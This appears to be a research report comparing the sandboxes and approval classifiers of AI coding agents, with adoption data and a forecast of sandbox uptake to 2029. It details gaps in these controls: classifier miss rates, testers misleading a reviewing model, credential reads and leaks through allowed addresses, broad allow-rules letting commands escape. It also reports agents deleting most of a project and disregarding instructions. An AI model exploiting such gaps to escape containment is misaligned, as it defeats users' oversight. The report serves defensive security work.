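Harnesses also differ in who approves an exception. Codex asks the user by default but can send the request to a second model instead, and Cursor normally leaves the decision to a classifier. In Claude Code, the user decides in manual mode and a classifier decides in auto mode. In no-prompt mode there is no check, so whenever a command fails in the sandbox, the model can rerun it outside. Anthropic offers a strict setting that disables these reruns. By contrast, if the user turns off Codex's prompts but keeps its sandbox, Codex does what it can within the sandbox's limits.

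### Defaults by product

Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards in six of these harnesses, all but Zed. They listed the sandbox as on by default in Codex and Cursor, opt-in in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot, and missing from OpenCode. The makers' documentation matches their list on all six defaults but differs on how the sandboxes work. For example, they listed Landlock as Codex's isolation tool, whereas OpenAI's documentation lists bubblewrap and seccomp for Linux. They listed only bubblewrap for Claude Code, which uses Seatbelt on Macs, and only Docker for Gemini CLI, which also supports Seatbelt, a Windows sandbox and several other kinds of Linux container.

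Whether an agent has a sandbox also depends on the operating system. On Windows, several agents have one only inside WSL2, a Microsoft feature that runs Linux within Windows.

| Agent | Date of documentation | Sandbox by default | Where the sandbox works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | December 2026 | Off | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |
| Codex | May and June 2026 | On | macOS, Linux, WSL2, Windows |
| Cursor | November 2026 | On | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |
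| GitHub Copilot | November 2026 | Off | macOS, Linux, recent versions of Windows 11 |
| Gemini CLI | August 2026 | Off | macOS, Linux, Windows |
| OpenCode | Undated | None | Nowhere |
| Zed | Undated (version 1.14 onwards) | On | macOS, Linux, WSL |

Claude Code's default protection is a classifier. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode, which uses the classifier, would be the default for individual and team plans. The classifier and the sandbox work independently, and users can combine them, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's engineers describe the classifier as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", but new users get the classifier without the sandbox. Part of the classifier's appeal is probably that it rarely interrupts work, since it blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands.

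Cursor uses both a sandbox and a classifier. Its Auto-review mode, the recommended default since May 2026, runs any command on the user's trusted list. It sends other commands to the sandbox if they can work there, and the classifier reviews the rest, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*.

Copilot's local sandbox is newer; GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, the sandbox is still in preview on macOS, Linux and WSL2 and experimental on Windows, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. That may be why it is off by default, although VS Code's documentation advises users to turn it on where they can.

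Gemini CLI also has a separate sandbox for individual tools. Google's documentation explains how to turn it off, so some users may have it on without having requested it. Gemini CLI stopped serving people on Google's free and individual plans on June 18, 2026, and Google directed them to its Antigravity products (Google, *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*). Businesses and people with paid access keys can still use it (Virtualization Review, *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, 2026). In Antigravity's command-line version, users again have to turn the sandbox on, but it then blocks the network by default (Vayghan, *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*).

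OpenCode, an open source agent, shows approval prompts but does not claim that they isolate anything. OpenCode's *Security* says the prompts are meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing, and recommends a Docker container to anyone who needs isolation.

### What the sandboxes block

The second comparison lists the default limits for the six agents that have a sandbox, once it is turned on. The Copilot row describes its command-line version, and the Gemini CLI row describes its behavior on a Mac.

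| Agent | Files | Network | Who can let a command out | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Writes in the project, reads most files | Only addresses on a list that starts empty | User, classifier or standing rule | File and web tools, MCP servers |
| Codex | Writes in the project, reads most files | Off | User or reviewing model | MCP servers |
| Cursor | Writes in the project, reads most files | Built-in list of addresses | Classifier, then sometimes the user | Trusted commands, MCP tools, web fetches |
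| Copilot | Writes in the project and some caches, reads selected folders | Open | User | Built-in file tools |
| Gemini CLI | Writes in the project, reads most files | Open | User | Little, since the sandbox encloses the whole program |
| Zed | Writes in the project except `.git`, reads most files | Off | User | File editing, MCP servers, other companies' agents |

To steal a password, a command has to read it and then send it somewhere. Claude Code, Codex and Zed mainly block the sending. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that sandboxed commands can by default read credential files, such as those in the SSH folder. Copilot mainly blocks the reading. Its sandbox excludes most of the user's home directory but allows internet access. Gemini CLI's default on a Mac protects files from damage but does little against theft, because it blocks neither reading nor sending.

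As another safeguard for credentials, Copilot gives sandboxed commands placeholders instead of the user's real Git and GitHub credentials. A proxy on the user's machine substitutes the real ones only in requests to approved addresses. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* warns that a command the user allows to run outside the sandbox runs with its ordinary settings, which can include real secrets. Unlike Claude Code and Codex, Copilot also runs MCP servers inside the sandbox by default.

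Cursor's built-in list contains nearly 100 addresses, mostly sites that developers download software from. Some, such as GitHub, also accept uploads. After Cowork leaked files through a permitted address, Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything a program can do there. By that standard, Cursor's sandbox allows a great deal. But a developer who installs packages every day will see far fewer failures with it than with Codex's default.

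Cursor has loosened its sandbox. In version 2.0, sandboxed commands had no network access by default, and a command needed the user's approval to run outside the sandbox (Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*). Now the list of addresses that sandboxed commands can reach is open by default, and a classifier can approve rerunning a command outside the sandbox. Microsoft similarly softened UAC after users tired of its prompts. In October 2026, Cursor added a stricter option that asks before the agent reads files outside the project. Cursor's *Run Modes* shows that the older, open setting is still the default.

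Most of these sandboxes try to stop a command from changing the agent's own settings. Codex makes its settings folder read-only even when it is inside the project. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists protected files for Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Claude Code, since a developer may use several agents on one project.

### When the sandbox cannot start

By default, Claude Code runs commands unconfined when its sandbox cannot start. In the Copilot app, by contrast, a command fails with an explanation when Windows or Linux cannot enforce the chosen policy, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. In May 2026, Cursor asked for approval before running commands if the Linux kernel lacked the necessary Landlock features (Cursor's *Terminal*).

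Vendors also differ in how they handle Ubuntu's restriction on namespaces, which stops bubblewrap from working on version 24.04. Cursor's desktop version installs the AppArmor profile it needs, while Anthropic tells users to add a profile for bubblewrap themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI gave users a one-line command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine.

### Codex on Windows

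In September 2025 Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or choose full access mode. Wiesen explains that OpenAI's engineers considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all.

AppContainer was too narrow for an agent that might run any tool on the machine. Windows Sandbox can run almost any program, in a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. But Codex has to work on the developer's real files with the developer's own tools, and OpenAI would have had to set up the virtual machine and connect it to them. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

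Windows integrity levels seemed simpler. They label programs and files as low, medium or high, and a program cannot write to a file with a higher label than its own. If OpenAI had run the agent's commands at the low level and given the project folder a matching label, every other low-level program on the machine could have written to the developer's code too. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox uses this method, and Google warns that the low labels remain after the session ends.

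OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox, and the first version did not require administrator rights. Windows gives every user and group an identifier, and each file has a list of the identifiers that may change it. The engineers created an identifier that belonged to no real user and allowed it to write in the project folder, except in protected places such as `.git`. Every Windows process has a token that determines what it may do, and the engineers ran the agent's commands with a restricted one. This token carried a short list of identifiers, including the new one, and a write succeeded only if both the user and at least one identifier on the list had permission. A command could edit the project but not, for example, the user's tax returns.

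Blocking network access was harder, because installing Windows Firewall rules generally requires administrator rights. The prototype instead changed settings that many programs check before connecting, so their traffic went to a dead address. It also placed fake versions of tools such as SSH where the system would find them before the real ones. These measures stopped many common tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, as some harmless programs normally do. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says it would not have stopped hostile code.

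Administrator rights alone would not have fixed the prototype, because the firewall cannot recognise a process by the extra identifier on its token. A rule against Python would have blocked every Python program on the machine, and a rule against the user would have blocked the user's other programs as well. To block only the agent's commands, Codex had to run them under a different user account.

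The redesigned sandbox creates two Windows accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one, and commands allowed to use the network run under the other. Codex needs administrator approval during setup to create the accounts and the firewall rules. Windows users normally can't read each other's files, so the setup must also give both accounts permission to read the developer's profile folder and the main program folders. Codex can't reliably start a restricted process under another account, so a second program already running under that account starts each command.

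InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) covered the design in June 2026, nine months after the work began. On other systems, OpenAI could build on existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The extra work Windows requires helps explain why Claude Code still has no sandbox there outside WSL2, though Anthropic does not give that reason.

Codex still includes both versions of its Windows sandbox. *Codex CLI Windows Sandbox Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the version with separate accounts as recommended and the version without administrator setup as a fallback. Developers whose employers don't give them administrator rights may have to use the fallback. Commands run in the fallback count towards the contained share, although it firmly enforces only the limit on writing files.

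Microsoft has since made this kind of sandbox easier to build. Copilot's sandbox uses MXC, a Microsoft technology for isolating programs on macOS, Linux and Windows. On Windows, it requires version 25H2 or 26H1 of Windows 11 with particular updates, so developers there will get it only as their computers are updated, as with the protections that required new versions of Android.

### Why Cowork got a virtual machine

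Anthropic contains Claude in three ways. In the chat service claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, a program that handles system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the server's kernel. This doesn't expose the user's computer, but Claude can't work on the files there.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and at first relied on approval prompts for writing files, running commands and using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed users were paying less attention to the prompts, and it later added a sandbox. A sandbox built from Seatbelt or bubblewrap adds little delay, whereas a virtual machine has to start an operating system.

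The lighter design depends on the user to judge exceptions. Anthropic expects this of developers, who already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. But developers who can judge a request may not always do so, and the testers in Anthropic's later study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork, which is meant for office workers, that didn't depend on the user's approval. Cowork's virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folders that the user shares, plus a settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A folder can also be read-only, or writable with deletion blocked, which protects against one of the most common agent mistakes.

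At first the whole agent, including the harness, ran inside the virtual machine. This was strict, because no program outside could let a command out. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic then moved the harness outside and kept only code execution inside. It says this reduced security only minimally, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the code can reach.

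Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to communicate with a database or another program on the user's computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, so even the strictest of Anthropic's local designs has the same gap as Claude Code's sandbox.

The virtual machine also hid the agent from companies' security teams. Many companies install software that monitors what programs do on each employee's computer, but it detects Cowork only as a single process and cannot monitor what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A security team may therefore prefer a weaker sandbox that it can monitor live.

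Sandboxes have had flaws too. In Anthropic's products, the flaws were in the parts the company wrote itself, not in the established isolation tools.

### Agents that run in the cloud

A developer can also keep an agent off the laptop. Several providers run agents on their own machines and supply the isolation, so the user configures little of it. Cursor gives each cloud agent its own machine and never asks the user to approve an action. Copilot's cloud version uses temporary Linux environments that GitHub hosts, according to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*.

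Codex's cloud version runs each task in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the project's packages, and it has access to any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. The `npm install` from the earlier example would run during setup and need no exception. This arrangement works less well if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package.

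Running an agent in the cloud removes the danger to the developer's personal files, but the agent still has a copy of the code and any access the user grants to outside services. For example, an agent with permission to deploy a website can still deploy a broken one. VS Code's security guide also warns users not to assume that their local sandbox or approval settings apply to a cloud session.

The contained share also excludes commands run in the cloud. If developers moved their riskiest work to cloud agents, they would be safer, but the contained share could stay the same or fall.

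### Ready-made isolation for other agents

A harness without a good sandbox can run inside one made by someone else. Docker sells a tool that runs the whole harness in a microVM on the developer's computer, and it supports Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and several other agents. Each microVM has a private copy of Docker's own container software, so an agent can use containers, which the built-in sandboxes often prevent. Docker turns approval prompts off by default, reasoning that the microVM provides the protection.

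Hosted services run an agent's commands on another company's machines but leave the harness where it is. Tensorlake, which sells such a service, offers a plugin for OpenCode that sends shell commands and file operations to a disposable microVM, while web searches still run from the developer's computer. Tensorlake's *OpenCode Is Powerful. That's Exactly the Problem* reports that the microVM took 2.3 seconds to start on the first command, and that the agent then copied a real project, reorganised its code and passed all 184 tests. One successful demonstration by the seller is little evidence of how the service would handle a project that depends on local databases or private servers.

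A small company building its own agent has less isolation software to write if it uses these products. It can also use the open source package behind Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic publishes separately. The company still has to decide which folders, credentials and addresses the agent needs. Docker lets a team put those choices in one file, along with the agent's tools, but someone has to write the file and update it when the agent's work changes.

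## How many developers run agents contained, and why others do not

In a small 2026 survey, 38% of people who used coding agents said they ran them in an isolated environment. Cursor reported in February 2026 that a third of requests ran in its sandbox. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of requests, so neither gives the contained share, which is a share of commands.

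### The SideKernel survey

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people before building a microVM sandbox for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 were using an isolation environment, 7 had used one but stopped, and 35 had never used one.

If those 68 people were a random sample of agent users, the 95% interval for current use would run from about 28% to 50%. But Prasakis recruited them through a personal professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and course forums and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. A third of them worked in cybersecurity. If those 23 people were twice as likely as the other 45 to use a sandbox, the rate among the others would be about 29%. A larger sample from the same places would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias from recruiting there. Prasakis thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%.

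The survey may also have missed some containment. Seven of the 35 people who had never used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had that sandbox on, 33 of the 68 agent users, or 49%, were running agents in some kind of sandbox. But the seven may not have checked that it was on, and most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that even a sandbox the user has turned on may fall back without notice if the agent runs inside a container that lacks a required feature.

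The current users mostly relied on separate tools. Twelve used Docker's microVMs, nine used a full virtual machine, and seven used Nono, an open source sandbox. The survey counted people who use one of these tools once a week the same as people who always work inside one.

### What the makers' data show

Cursor's figure comes from *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which it published on February 18, 2026. The figure covers only platforms where the sandbox works, which excludes Windows outside WSL2, so the share of all Cursor requests must have been lower than a third.

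One request can lead to dozens of commands or to none, and some commands in a sandboxed request may run outside the sandbox because the user has put them on the trusted list. Cursor's sandbox was still fairly new, and had first been released only to individual subscribers on Macs. Users could also choose a mode that asked about every command or one that ran everything.

OpenAI has published a figure that comes closer to measuring how much agent use is contained. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an "illustrative" snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, of which 9,280 (93%) stayed within the sandbox. But the snapshot covers a mode that keeps the sandbox on, so it leaves out everyone in full access mode. OpenAI's own staff are also unlikely to be typical users.

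Anthropic's data cover permission settings, not containment. A quarter of interactive sessions start in no-prompt mode, and some of these may run inside a container, as Anthropic recommends for unattended work. Many sessions in the other modes have no sandbox.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prasakis | Agent users who currently use an isolation environment | 38% |
| Cursor | Requests that run sandboxed, on supported platforms | About 33% |
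| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex actions that stay in the sandbox, in one mode at OpenAI | 93% |
| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code sessions that start in no-prompt mode | 25% |

Cursor's and OpenAI's figures are compatible, because the overall share will be low if most users leave the sandbox off, even if it contains nearly every command for those who have it on. Any figure from early 2026 may be out of date, because so many people have started using agents since. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two Stack Overflow surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

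### Why people never start, or stop

Most non-users in Prasakis's survey, 21 of 35, said they had never considered using a sandbox. Eleven didn't know of any good options, nine thought the security benefit was not worth the effort, and only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Respondents could choose several reasons from a list, and the list may have steered their answers.

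Six of the seven people who had tried a sandbox and stopped gave a different reason, which was that the security benefit was not worth the effort. Seven people are too few to support a percentage, but their answers suggest that getting people to try a sandbox is not enough to keep them using it.

Prasakis also asked the 33 current and former users what had gone wrong. Eight complained of having to set up their tools, settings and logins again inside the sandbox, and eight had trouble with networking. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the rest of the computer. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

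Many of these complaints are about virtual machines, which start without the developer's tools and files. A sandbox built into the harness normally uses the tools already on the computer, so it avoids much of the setup but not the networking problems.

Developers who doubt the benefit have a point, because much of the recorded harm could have happened inside a sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in their collection involved harm outside the project, including the theft of secrets, which many sandboxes let commands read. In most cases, therefore, the harm was to files that the agent needed permission to edit. Version control can often restore those files, but not work the developer hasn't yet committed.

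Knowing about the risks may not change what developers do. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than developers who knew of none. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users may hear about more incidents and see more prompts. But it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make developers more careful.

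The same developers did seem to want limits on agents. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished too quickly.

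### The time a sandbox saves

DEP and address randomization gave developers no help with their daily work, whereas a sandbox can save them time by removing approval prompts.

Sandboxing can spare developers many permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts. It reported that its sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, so a developer who would have seen 100 sees 16. Cursor reported a smaller benefit, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. If users chose whether to use Cursor's sandbox, part of that difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

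By August 2026 the approval rate in Claude Code had reached 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, according to Anthropic. A high approval rate does not mean that users want the agent to do everything they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a preference.

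A sandbox does not eliminate permission prompts. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed to go outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user in manual mode. At that rate, a session of 300 commands would produce about 22 prompts, far more than the two that Windows users tolerated in Microsoft's test.

How much time a sandbox saves also depends on what the developer would otherwise do. It saves a lot over answering every prompt, but none over full access mode, which needs no configuration. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

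A third way to avoid prompts is to write a standing rule that allows certain commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent do almost anything by writing a Python program to do it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed all commands that start with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

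Experience may further weaken the incentive to use a sandbox. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Developers who already see few approval prompts have less to gain from a sandbox that removes them.

### When the sandbox blocks legitimate work

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports that show how a sandbox can lose users. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness with no demonstrated harm in 83. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label all 290, then reviewed the agent's work.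 A report could have more than one cause.

In 41 reports, the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. Others were too loose and left project files or shared credentials exposed. In 80 reports, some of which may overlap with these, actions ran under automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues attribute the use of automatic approval to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

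Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated prompts to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely. Suppose a project's tests need a database that the sandbox blocks. Each time the agent runs the tests, they fail, and the harness asks the user to approve running them again outside the sandbox. By the tenth request, the user knows that the tests will never work inside the sandbox, and may switch to full access mode. This ends the requests, but it also removes the limits on every other command.

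A protection that someone turns off for one task can stay off for the next. One Cursor user disabled a setting that prevented file deletion, so that the agent could clean up duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

We cannot tell from these reports how often any of this happens. Developers rarely write a public report about a sandbox that worked, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Several of the harnesses also had no sandbox on by default, so sandboxes had fewer chances to cause trouble. For these reasons, we cannot conclude that automatic approval is twice as common a problem as a badly fitting sandbox.

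Cursor's users describe similar failures. In January and February 2026, they reported on its forum that sandboxed agents could not run tests, work with GitHub, connect to a server on the same computer or use `mv`, the command that moves files. One user complained that there was no way to keep the list of trusted commands without the sandbox. In May, users still reported problems with looking up internet addresses and with Ubuntu's restriction on namespaces. People mostly post on a support forum when something fails, so these reports, too, are weak evidence of how common the failures are. But tests, Git and local servers are part of most developers' daily work, and developers will find it hard to keep a sandbox on if it blocks them.

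### Written rules as a substitute

A developer can write an instruction instead of configuring a boundary. Claude Code reads a text file called CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe the project and tell the agent how to behave. A rule might forbid the agent from publishing a package or deleting production data. The model will often follow the rule, but the file can't block the action if the model doesn't.

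Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied how many of these rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for words such as "must" and "never" and found 4,661 passages. A language model classed 870 of these as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 passages. When they required a control to cover the whole rule, the estimate fell to 4.4%, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

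The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and public projects may differ from private ones. Even where the search found a control, the developer may not have turned it on.

Most of the rules have no matching control because they depend on context or meaning. For example, Claude Code can block the command `npm publish`, but it has no built-in control to enforce a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because that requires judging what counts as a secret. Of the 144 matches the language model found, only five were to a sandbox, and nearly all the others were to permission rules for particular commands or files.

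A sandbox therefore cannot replace most of the rules developers write for agents, although it can limit the damage when an agent breaks one. If an agent writes a customer's password to a log, a sandbox with no network access stops the agent's commands from sending the log anywhere. Written rules cannot replace a sandbox either. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context when it shortened a long session, so even a model that always followed instructions would have missed it.

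Developers who write security rules could still feel protected by them and skip the sandbox. A CLAUDE.md file doesn't show which of its rules Claude Code can enforce. Yan did not measure whether people who write security rules are less likely to use a sandbox.

People may also be poor at writing limits in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model decide.

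### Model-based approval as a substitute

Claude Code's auto mode competes more strongly with the sandbox, because it also removes most prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview in March, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

The design trades some safety for fewer interruptions. A fast first check reviews each risky action, and a slower second check reconsiders any that the first flags as suspicious. In tests Anthropic published, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. Adding the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreach missed to 17%.

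The false-block rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees and is fairly precise. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on Apollo's set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

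A harder test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about tasks such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. They varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake would do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Vague requests test the classifier's known weakness, judging whether the user has consented, and most requests in ordinary work are less ambiguous. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases the testers choose.

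OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex can use a second model, instead of the user, to review exceptions to the sandbox, while the agent stays inside the same sandbox with the same limits. Of the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot that needed to leave the sandbox, the reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, a user would see about one prompt in every eleven sessions of 300 commands, instead of 22 prompts per session, and would have much less reason to turn the sandbox off.

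The reviewing model can make mistakes too. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. The sandbox makes these mistakes matter less, because most actions stay inside it.

In Claude Code, by contrast, auto mode stops most prompts without any configuration, which removes the main everyday reason to turn on the sandbox. Anthropic designed auto mode for people who were already skipping prompts, and most of them lose no containment by switching. But a developer who was about to turn on the sandbox because they were tired of prompts may now never do it.

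Auto mode may make those developers safer even if it leaves them uncontained. It ignores standing rules that are broad enough to allow any code, such as the one for Python, so the classifier checks commands that used to run unchecked. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to auto mode.

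The best test of whether auto mode displaced sandbox use would be to compare how many Claude Code sessions ran in the sandbox before and after auto mode became the default on August 14. Anthropic's announcement of the change gives figures on prompts, standing rules and no-prompt mode, but none on sandbox use.

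## A forecast of uptake to the end of 2029

In December 2026, about a fifth of the commands that agents run on developers' own machines probably run inside a sandbox. The central estimates for that share are 30% at the end of 2027 and 45% at the end of 2029. The ranges are wide, mainly because uptake depends so much on whether Anthropic turns on Claude Code's sandbox by default.

The probabilities and estimates of the contained share in this section are this report's own. No maker has published the contained share, so several of the inputs are guesses. The tables list each input separately so that readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate.

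### How long earlier protections took

The table groups earlier protections by how they spread. It counts years from introduction for opt-in protections, and from the change of default or the start of the rule for the others. Surveys were rare, so "by year 7" means that a survey in year 7 found that coverage, which may have come earlier.

| Route | Protection | Introduced | Default or rule changed | Half covered | Nine-tenths covered |
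|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | DEP in popular Windows programs | 2004 | 2010, in Microsoft's linker | By year 7 | Not by year 8 |
| Opt-in | ASLR in the files of popular Windows programs | 2007 | 2010, in Microsoft's linker | By year 6 | Not by year 6 |
| Opt-in | Stack protector in routers and similar devices | 2005 | No general change | Not by about year 15 | Not by about year 15 |
| Opt-in | Sandbox in Mac apps outside Apple's store | 2011 | By 2019, in Xcode | Not by year 13 | Not by year 13 |
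| On by default | Windows XP firewall | 2001 | 2004 | No count | No count |
| On by default | UAC on Windows Vista | 2007 | 2007 | At once | Nearly, within about a year |
| On by default | PIE on Fedora and Debian | 2003 | 2015 and 2017 | At once on Fedora | By year 5 on Debian |
| Required | SELinux on Android | 2013 | 2014 | No count | No count |
| Required | Sandbox in Mac App Store apps | 2011 | 2012 | No early count | By year 6 |

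None of the opt-in protections had reached 90% coverage when researchers last counted, and two had not reached 50%. In the measured cases where the default changed, coverage passed 50% almost immediately.

This comparison makes defaults look more effective than they are. Software makers tend to turn on protections by default when they already work with most programs, as Debian did with PIE after testing its whole archive. A sandbox that often blocks legitimate work could have lower uptake, even if it is on by default. The UAC figure also leaves out everyone who was still using Windows XP.

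For protections that eventually became defaults, much of the delay in uptake came before the default changed. Eight of the nine rows describe a protection that was off or optional at first. At least two of those became a default or a requirement within two years, and at least four did within four years. Eight famous cases are a small sample, and the Mac sandbox is counted twice among them, but they give a starting point for guessing when a maker will turn a protection on by default or require it.

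### The logistic curve, and what it misses

Forecasters often use a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to describe how a technology spreads:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s is the share of people using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling that the share approaches, m is the time when the share reaches half of L, and k sets the speed of growth. The curve follows from assuming that the share grows at a rate of k × s × (1 − s/L). Growth starts slowly because few people have the technology and can recommend it, and it slows again near the ceiling because few people remain to persuade.

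Suppose 10% of a product's users turn on its sandbox in the first year and 20% have it on a year later. If uptake follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of having it on (users with it divided by users without it) grow by the same factor each year. Here they rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the share reaches 36% after another year, then 56%, then 74%.

But the ceiling may be lower, perhaps because only 40% of users will ever turn the setting on. The same two measurements then give forecasts of 30%, 36% and 39%. Two years of data are not enough to tell whether nearly everyone will eventually use a sandbox or whether uptake will stall below half, and the data on agent sandboxes cover less than two years.

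Uptake stops following the curve if the maker changes the default. If the maker turns the sandbox on for everyone and 30% of users turn it off, the share using it jumps from 20% to 70% as soon as users install the update. That rise would have taken almost three years on the faster of the two curves. The jump is smaller if the maker leaves existing users' settings alone. For example, if half the users joined after the change, the share would be 45%.

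When several makers change their defaults at different times, total uptake can look like a smooth S-curve even though uptake within each product rose in one step. A curve fitted to the total may then predict steady growth even though the next change depends on one company's decision. The forecast below therefore treats each product separately and uses the logistic curve only to check the predicted pace.

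### Breaking the contained share into parts

The contained share of agents' commands is the sum of each product's contribution. That contribution is four shares multiplied together: the product's share of all agents' commands, the share of those commands run on platforms where its sandbox works, the share of users on those platforms who have the sandbox on, and the share of those users' commands that do not fall back to running outside it.

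Suppose two products each run half of all commands. Each supports platforms that account for 80% of its commands, and 10% of sandboxed users' commands fall back. The first product has its sandbox on by default, and 30% of users opt out. The second leaves it off, and 20% opt in.

- First product: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 25.2%
- Second product: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 7.2%

The contained share is 32.4%. If the second maker turns its sandbox on by default and also has a 30% opt-out rate, its contribution rises to 25.2% and the total to 50.4%. The result depends heavily on the opt-out rate.

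| Users who opt out | First product on by default | Both on by default | Gain from the second default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.6% | 64.8% | 25.2 points |
| 30% | 32.4% | 50.4% | 18.0 points |
| 50% | 25.2% | 36.0% | 10.8 points |
| 70% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 3.6 points |

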